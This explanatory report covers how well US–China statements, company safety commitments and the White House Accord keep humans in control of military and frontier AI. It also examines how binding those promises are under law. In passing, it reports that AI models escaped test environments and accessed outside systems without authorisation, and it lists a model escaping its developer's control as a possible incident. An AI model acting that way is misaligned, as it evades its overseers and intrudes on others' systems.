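The United States and China first made this statement together in Lima, but other pledges by nuclear powers came close to it. In January 2022, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint declaration, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* printed in full. Each country said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control, but it arguably covers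 part of the problem, because a launch caused by a software error would be unintended.

Later that year, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly promised human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. The United States put the same idea into the February 2023 draft of its Political Declaration, then dropped it. "Informing" a decision plausibly includes early warning and targeting advice, so the Lima sentence is narrower than what the United States had already promised. The narrower wording may have been as much as China would accept.

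The nuclear powers were less willing to support a text drafted by other states. A year after Lima, neither the United States, China, nor any other nuclear-armed state supported Mexico's UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

This does not show that either country had abandoned the Lima sentence. A command system includes sensors and communications, which the sentence does not cover, and a government could keep humans in control of the launch decision while refusing outside scrutiny of the rest. The United States had also objected that autumn to UN norm-setting on military AI in general, so it would probably have resisted this text whatever it contained.

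### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome on the television channel CNBC, using the abbreviation SI for "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has three versions of the understanding, all from the same interview:

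- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first is very broad and, taken literally, would rule out the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. The second applies only to "major" actions, and shooting down one missile may not be major. The third is narrower still, because it concerns only the launch of an operation. A general could approve the start of a campaign and then let software choose every target in it.

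Bessent did not define his key terms. "Major" could depend on the number of people at risk, the type of weapon or the chance of escalation, and a cyberattack on a power grid would be major by some of these measures but not others. "Autonomous" is also unclear, as the long dispute in Geneva over its definition shows.

The word "involved" may matter most, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The revised US targeting doctrine envisions systems in which a person only monitors what the AI initiates. That person is involved in some sense, so the Pentagon could field such systems and claim to respect the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's military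 wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.

VOA also reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers all AI, civilian as well as military, but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presents it as Xi's own proposal, without saying that Trump accepted it.

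Trump's remarks were general too. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. He did not mention military decisions in either remark.

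| Statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | White House readout | Official summary |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Government statement |
| AI always under human control (November 2026) | No matching statement from the summit | Xi's words, in Xinhua's report |
| No autonomous AI in "major military actions" (November 2026) | Bessent's account on television | Absent from Xinhua's report |

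The leaders did publish a common text that day, together with Vladimir Putin. The last of its four points reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, published in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that all three governments had published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names. Washington and Beijing could evidently agree on wording when they wanted to. But the omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's account, because Russia would also have had to accept a sentence on human control.

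Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed, because he leads the US side in the AI talks with China. But he also had an interest in making the trip look productive, and the White House had already overstated one agreement with Beijing about AI. In September it announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but China's written statement on the same summit used "AI", as did Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. The safest conclusion is that the presidents talked about keeping people in charge of military AI and did not disagree.

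### The dialogue and the incident channel

The September 2026 agreement is better documented, because each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost identical apart from the names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents.

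The two governments held one session of the dialogue before the summit. Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reported a statement by China's Commerce Ministry on 24 September that the two sides had held their first talks on AI within their trade negotiation mechanism. The Biden administration had already held a dialogue on AI with China, according to the Lima readout. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the September session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the two governments set the next one for 27 November 2026.

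In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not claim that the line was working. He also expected the two sides to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

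Nobody has explained what would count as a serious incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Candidates include a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack by AI agents, and a military system that fires by mistake. Different people would learn of each of these, so the definition affects who has to be connected to the channel.

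A military accident might not go through the AI dialogue at all, because that dialogue belongs to the trade talks and the two armed forces have their own working group on crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. If Bessent's "major military actions" need a definition, the officials with the relevant knowledge are mostly in the military talks.

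The governments might also have nothing to report. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies do not currently supply the information such a channel needs. No US federal law specifically requires an AI company to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September does not require reports to regulators either. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make reporting compulsory.

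If an American company's model broke into a Chinese firm's servers, the American company might be the first to know. The US government could not warn the Chinese government until the company reported the break-in, and the Chinese government might reasonably suspect that the delay was deliberate. That suspicion could damage the trust that the channel was intended to build.

According to Lee and Hedlin, China has the opposite weakness. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no central body that specialises in AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models. The United States does have a specialised testing centre, but its annual budget is only $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million,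 although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing mandatory and set rules for independent auditors, and they want Beijing to back its agencies' authority with the technical expertise it lacks. Their objection is strong for incidents at companies, but it applies much less to military incidents, because an army does not need a reporting law to learn that one of its own weapons has misfired. The obstacle in military cases is that a government may not admit the misfire to a rival.

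Trump has indicated that the United States would limit what it shares. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. A country can warn a rival about an accident without revealing how its models work, but a useful warning would have to include some technical detail, such as what the system could do and how it got out.

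### A cheap promise or a first step

A sceptic could argue that each country has promised only what it would do anyway. Sullivan's account supports this view of the Lima statement. If neither country was about to let AI launch nuclear weapons, neither gave anything up, and their compliance since then is poor evidence that the promise restrains them. Outsiders also have almost no way to inspect launch procedures, which states guard closely.

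A non-binding promise can still help in a trust dilemma, but only if the other side learns something from it. Even if A intends to cut, it prefers that B restrain, because A then gets 2 instead of 1 in the earlier example. So A will promise restraint whatever it intends, and B learns little from the promise.

China's behaviour in 2024 complicates this argument. If accepting the words had no consequences, China had no reason to refuse similar ones in Seoul, yet it did. Washington might therefore have learned something about Chinese intentions when China accepted them in Lima two months later. But if China's objection in Seoul was to the forum, Washington could learn less from the later acceptance. Sullivan refused to discuss the change, so both explanations remain possible.

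Sullivan's reading is more hopeful. A shared sentence gives later negotiators a starting point, and it may be easier to extend an existing principle to early warning than to introduce the whole subject. The sentence about nuclear war offers a precedent. Ozimek traces it to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The sentence was part of the series of talks that produced the treaty, though it did not itself cause the treaty.

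The later history of the same sentence is less encouraging, because governments can evidently go on agreeing that nobody should fight a nuclear war while the limits on their arsenals disappear. The five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, and three of them repeated it in Shenzhen. Between those two statements, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired, in February 2026, and the Pentagon projected that China would have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

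The record on AI is still short and mixed. If Bessent is right, the subject has widened in two years from one nuclear decision to all major military actions, which is how a baseline should develop. But the newer understanding, from Shenzhen, is weaker in form because it rests on a television interview rather than a published sentence like the one from Lima.

Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That may be nearly right for a nuclear launch, because a leader gains little from handing that decision to a machine, but it is probably wrong for conventional warfare, where armed forces want to remove people from decisions to act faster than an enemy. On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump said that the two countries could establish safeguards together and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit,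 signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). To define "major military actions" precisely, each government would have to name the fast systems it was willing to do without.

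## What AI companies have promised

The presidents in Shenzhen left "major military actions" undefined. AI companies have gone further in one respect, because many of them have promised to write down in advance what they would consider too dangerous to build or release. They did so in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. (That summit was about AI safety in general. The REAIM summit on military AI took place in Seoul four months later.)

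### What a signatory must publish

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The full text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What the company will do | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks effectively | I | Assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training is only "as appropriate" |
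| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check how close each model is | Home governments have a say "as appropriate" |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | The company picks the safeguards |
| | IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | The company assesses the remaining risk |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
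| 2. Be accountable | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Resources must be "sufficient" |
| 3. Be transparent to outsiders | VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments | It may withhold some risky or commercially sensitive details |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks | "If at all" |

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments do not list specific severe risks, so each company has to decide which ones its models could pose. It sets thresholds for those risks, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It also describes its safeguards and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. Paragraph VIII requires it to say how outsiders are involved, but allows it to say that they are not.

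The signatories separately affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (having people try to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased models from theft, and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. They promise only "to work toward" sharing information.

The companies say they "will" do each of the eight things they promise, and "should" mostly describes how they will do them. This is firmer wording than in the Political Declaration on military AI, where all ten measures use "should".

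### Who decides what is intolerable

Each company decides which risks are intolerable, since it writes its own framework and assesses its own models. Paragraph II of the commitments refers to thresholds at which risks "would be deemed intolerable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. Governments and other "trusted actors" should provide input, but none of them has to approve the result. According to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*, the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds when the commitments were launched.

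A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that can usefully help a trained chemist make a weapon, and another sets its threshold at a model that would let a novice succeed. The same model could cross the first threshold and fall well short of the second. The first company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, the second could release it, and both would have kept their commitments. Competition can therefore weaken the commitments without any company breaking them, because it rewards those that set higher thresholds.

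The text limits this discretion in two ways. It says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out a threshold like "unacceptable harm to society". The thresholds are also supposed to be public, so outsiders can compare them and notice when a company raises one. By contrast, a state that endorses the Political Declaration can privately decide, and later revise, how much testing is "appropriate".

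Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the European Union aimed, at the same summit, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Their examples included models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that can evade human oversight. Binding thresholds would have taken the decision away from the companies, but the governments promised only to work on proposals.

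### The promise to hold a model back

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. When a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue developing and deploying it only if the company assesses that the risks left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risks below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

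If a model can give dangerous help with chemical weapons but a filter reliably blocks that help, the residual risk falls and the company may release the model. If users keep getting around the filter and no other safeguard works, the company must neither release the model nor continue developing it. Stopping development matters because a thief could steal an unreleased model. The commitments do not specify whether the company has to delete what it has already trained.

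Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the same article, Jamie Moles, a manager at the cybersecurity firm ExtraHop, called the commitments "empty promises" based on vague principles. That seems too harsh for the text as a whole, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. It is a fairer description of paragraph IV, because the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs the assessment and judges the safeguards.

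The preamble gives companies even more discretion. Their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. Read narrowly, this lets a company revise its methods, for example by replacing an outdated test. But it also covers paragraph IV, so a company could claim that it may drop the promise to hold a model back as long as it gives reasons. To prevent this, a drafter would have to exempt paragraph IV.

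### Who signed

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea had two (Naver and Samsung Electronics), as did the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu AI from China.

The American companies Nvidia and Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai also joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no later additions. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the 20.

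The Chinese companies' signatures are notable because their government often declines texts of this kind. China was not among the 27 countries that wanted to develop shared thresholds, although Zhipu AI had just promised to set its own. China later refused two of the three REAIM texts. A drafter who needs both American and Chinese developers may therefore find it easier to recruit the companies than their governments.

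The signatures have limited value for coordination between the two countries. They do not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a company may sign partly to reassure foreign customers. The commitments also count a company's home government among the "trusted actors" that should receive details too sensitive to publish. Chinese and American companies could therefore each share those details only with their own government, and neither government would learn anything about the other country's models. Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, praised the commitments as a step forward in public transparency, but each company chooses what to make public.

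### How a safety framework turns the pledge into a rule

A safety framework is supposed to make a promise to keep risk below a threshold specific enough for engineers to act on, by linking test results to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Seoul commitments, illustrates how a test result leads to a safeguard in its treatment of chemical and biological weapons.

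1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make and use such a weapon.
2. It tests for that capability. Experts question the model about the difficult steps, and researchers can compare how far people get with the model and without it.
3. If the model has the capability, or if the company cannot rule it out, stronger safeguards apply. These include filters that block dangerous help and tighter security against theft.
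4. The company decides whether development and release can go ahead. Under the first version of the policy, it had to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic used the third step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. That was the cautious choice, but it exposed a weakness in the second step. A rule of the form "if the model can do this, apply that" depends on a test that gives a clear answer, and Anthropic often didn't have one. A company under more pressure could treat the same unclear result as permission to release its model without the stronger safeguards.

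The fourth step changed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The test and the filters can still operate as before, but the decision at the end now depends partly on other companies.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no thresholds. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, after several AI models had escaped their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases at Anthropic in which models accessed outside systems without authorisation, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

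The document, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four layers, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
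2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Almost all of these promises concern process, but the promise that models will not hack other systems concerns results. It is also unusually easy to test, because the victim of a break-in may notice it. The word "unintended" leaves a possible loophole, but a company would struggle to defend an attack on someone else's server by saying it was intended.

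The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a filter that it expects to stop 60 per cent of dangerous requests, and the auditor finds that it does, the auditor can report that the control works, although the model still answers the other 40 per cent. A drafter who wanted the auditor to judge the model itself would have to say so, and would need a safety standard to judge it against.

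National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* defends the basic design because banks and public companies already use internal controls, independent testing and board oversight, and because a general duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The article also lists gaps in the accord, which has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The accord does not define who counts as independent, so a company can choose and pay its own auditor. It does not require anyone to publish the findings, and it does not say what the board committee should do about a serious problem. Business Standard points out that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method.

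The companies do not promise to stop, either. The committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model until they are. A company could release a model in March, receive a critical audit in April and fix the problem in June without violating the accord. A board might insist on waiting, and the fourth layer at least ensures that the directors hear about the problem.

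AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, counts 308 words in the accord and objects to its use of "should" throughout. The closing passage quoted by The Tribune is a little firmer, saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". AI Central also argues that every signatory already had these controls, and that the companies could gain if Congress later made the arrangement law, because smaller competitors would have to build it from scratch. The accord does say that it may make sense to codify the steps over time.

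The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei had more reason to want a stronger text because he had been publicly calling for frontier development to slow down.

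### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December 2026 the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, met members of the administration's AI task force and set deadlines, which the accord had lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

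These dates weaken AI Central's claim that the accord introduced nothing new. If the signatories all had suitable teams and auditors already, they would not have needed a deadline to get them. But some companies may only have to rename an existing team or extend a contract.

The companies were to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards were due, so an auditor might start work without knowing what to check the controls against. The companies seem to have been aware of this problem. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

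AI companies take a legal risk when they write standards together. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so a joint promise to delay dangerous models would probably attract more suspicion than a joint promise to hire auditors. States do not face this problem when they agree to limit their weapons.

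According to Crowell & Moring, the government's next step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, due 120 days after Trump announced the force on 4 October. That deadline falls at the beginning of February 2027, just after the companies' second deadline, so the force may be able to see whether the companies met their own dates.

### When a rival does not hold back

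If a company cannot make a new model safe by its own standards and a competitor is about to release a similar one, the Seoul commitments still require the company to hold its model back, because paragraph IV makes no exception for what rivals do. The accord does not require the company to hold the model back, whatever the rival does.

In the earlier example with two rivals, A's promise under the Seoul commitments is to restrain even if B cuts, which leaves A with a payoff of 0. A company must give up the most to keep this promise when it has the strongest reason to abandon it. The accord avoids this problem because it calls for controls and audits that a company can maintain without falling far behind. For the same reason, it does little about the decision that competition distorts most.

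A company that wanted to follow its rival could also avoid openly breaking the Seoul commitments by how it sets its threshold. A threshold may take account of "other relevant risk factors", and the company could argue that once a similar model is on the market, its own adds hardly any risk. That argument is sometimes correct, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. A stronger text would therefore have to define risk as either the total danger or only what one company adds to it.

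All six companies that signed the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments (Nvidia joined in 2025), and the accord did not release them from those commitments. Anthropic's position is the most awkward, because the Seoul commitments make no exception for what rivals do, and its policy now makes delay depend on rivals. Its best defence is probably the sentence in the commitments saying that approaches "may evolve", because it did publish its reasons for changing its policy.

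## How binding each promise is

The Seoul commitments and the Political Declaration are both voluntary. Even if Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments when it made delay depend on its rivals, nobody could sue it under those commitments alone, and nobody could sue a state for ignoring the Declaration. But some voluntary texts leave more room for excuses than others, and governments have since passed laws that give some company promises more force than they had when the companies signed them.

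### A test with three parts

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compare international agreements by three properties:

- Obligation: whether a rule legally binds the party, so that others can use the procedures and remedies of the law against it.
- Precision: how clearly the rule defines what the party must do or must not do.
- Delegation: how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

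Each property is a matter of degree, and an agreement can have one without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, a duty so general that a breach would be hard to prove. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West principles on security and human rights, states made moderately precise commitments and explicitly declined to make them legally binding.

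Vague words do less damage where a court can interpret them. American competition law bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have spent more than a century working out what that covers. There is usually no such court between states, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the state that has to follow a vague rule usually interprets it too. The phrase "appropriate care" in the Political Declaration has this weakness.

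The test measures the form of a promise, not how much it demands, so a treaty that requires nothing difficult can score high. A more precise rule is also not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean 40. An instruction to drive slowly will slow them down, but a speed limit of 55 will not. Similarly, a conscientious army might do more if it is required to test "appropriately" than if it only has to meet a fixed minimum.

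### How the five texts score

The test was designed for states, but it also fits companies if obligation includes duties under domestic law. The grades below are judgments of the texts alone and don't account for any law that now backs them.

| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Low: the US government described it as "non-legally binding guidelines" | Low: each state decides what care, testing and oversight are "appropriate" | Low: endorsing states agreed only to keep talking |
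| Pathways to Action (2026) | Low: the text "invites" its readers to act | Low to medium: it names practices such as audit trails, but no deadlines or minimum standards | Low: it has no permanent body |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement (2024) | Low: the leaders affirmed a "need" in separate summaries | Medium: it concerns one identifiable decision, but does not define human control | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Low: they are voluntary, and the companies' approaches "may evolve" | Medium: companies had a deadline for publishing a framework, but each sets its own thresholds | Low: governments can comment, and a company may leave outsiders out |
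| White House Accord (2026) | Low: it is not legally enforceable | Low to medium: it has four defined layers, but no standard for judging the controls | Low to medium: an outside auditor checks the controls, but the company chooses the auditor |

All five score low on obligation. The Political Declaration is at the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale, the level for texts that expressly deny any intent to be legally bound. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, President Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but neither description gives anyone a right to enforce the accord.

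The texts differ more on precision. The nuclear statement is fairly precise because it covers so little. A president who let software decide to launch a missile would clearly break it, but it does not settle the harder cases of bad warning data and advance delegation. The Seoul commitments state the duty to publish a framework precisely but are vague about how dangerous a model may be.

The accord scores highest on delegation, by a small margin. Its auditor can report that a control has failed but cannot order a repair or rule on what the accord means. Abbott and colleagues' scale for settling disputes runs from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts with binding powers, and none of the five texts provides even for mediation.

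An agreement can be binding even if it scores low on delegation. Abbott and colleagues grade the US–Soviet arms control treaties as high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The two rivals accepted detailed legal limits on their most important weapons without letting a court judge their compliance. A binding agreement on military AI would probably look similar, and its drafters could start with precision, which needs no new institution.

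### Why governments choose informal agreements

Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often make weak promises. International law has few means of enforcement, so a state that wants to be believed should make its promises as credible as possible. Yet states regularly choose non-binding texts and leave out monitoring and dispute settlement.

Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a treaty makes a promise credible by staking the nation's reputation on it, and that governments do not always want to stake that much. Informal agreements are also faster to reach, can be kept quiet, need no ratification, and are easier to change or renounce.

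Speed and ratification both mattered for the military texts. The Political Declaration had 32 endorsements in less than nine months, while more than ten years of talks in Geneva have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. A US president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but the Biden administration could endorse its own declaration without asking the Senate.

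Secrecy explains less about the military AI texts, because their drafters wanted other states to join and so had to publish them. The classic case of a secret promise is the Cuban missile crisis, which ended partly because the United States privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey, but a promise like that cannot spread a norm.

The most troubling reason for a state to sign is that it can leave easily, because that also makes it less likely to stay. The Trump administration could drop its work on the Political Declaration without withdrawing from it.

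These reasons apply unevenly to companies.

| Reason for informality | Does it hold for companies? |
|---|---|
| Speed | Yes. Models change within months, and six executives could sign the accord on the same day. |
| Secrecy | Mostly not. A pledge impresses customers, staff and officials only if they know about it, and a secret agreement between competitors would look like collusion. |
| No ratification | Partly. Companies have no senate, but a binding contract between rivals would need approval from lawyers and boards and might break competition law. |
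| Easy exit | Yes. A company wants to be free to replace an outdated test, and also to follow a rival that drops its safeguards. |

Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives in the last row apart. A company that deletes a test may have found a better one, or it may be losing customers. Unlike great powers, companies also have a motive to influence the law that might otherwise replace the pledge. If a voluntary scheme works, legislators may decide they need not act, or they may use it as a template for a law that the signatories already meet.

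### What domestic law adds to the military promises

A non-binding promise can gain force at home if a government turns it into an order or a statute. The US Department of Defense already had such an order, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, when it helped write the Political Declaration. As revised in January 2023, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With specified exceptions, it also requires the reviews by senior officials that Steene and Jenks cited as an example of oversight.

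The directive binds people inside the department far more firmly than the declaration does. A programme manager who skips a required review has disobeyed an order and could lose the programme. But neither allies nor civilians whom a weapon might harm can enforce the directive.

The department can also change the directive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but does not require their consent. Because the directive is not a statute, the Pentagon board that can waive non-statutory requirements could exempt a particular weapon from the reviews while the directive remains in force.

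Human control over nuclear weapons has slightly firmer support because it also appears in a US statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month after the Lima meeting, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the Lima sentence in one respect, because it covers carrying out the order as well as making the decision.

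But it is a statement of policy that bans nothing and sets no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. A spending ban would have been much stronger, since an official who violated it would have broken the law.

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and he could change the policy he affirmed in Lima without a vote in any legislature. A domestic rule gives a rival some reassurance only if the leader who made the promise cannot easily revoke the rule. The United States offers a little of this reassurance where Congress has legislated, while China offers almost none.

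### What law adds to the company promises

California has gone furthest in making companies' own safety commitments legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

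SB 53 changes the promise by requiring a company to comply with its own framework. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework risked its reputation. Now the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General can bring the case. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

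New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk summarises the central duty as a requirement to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. The original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a company's first violation and $30 million for any later one, but the amended law cuts both by nine-tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York delegates more than California in one respect, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

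The European Union's AI Act binds companies whether or not they have made a pledge. A provider whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show this some other way.

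Consumer-protection law is older and more general. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking its promises. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A broken safety pledge would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to affect consumers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's policy on biological weapons.

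| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and adhere to it | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
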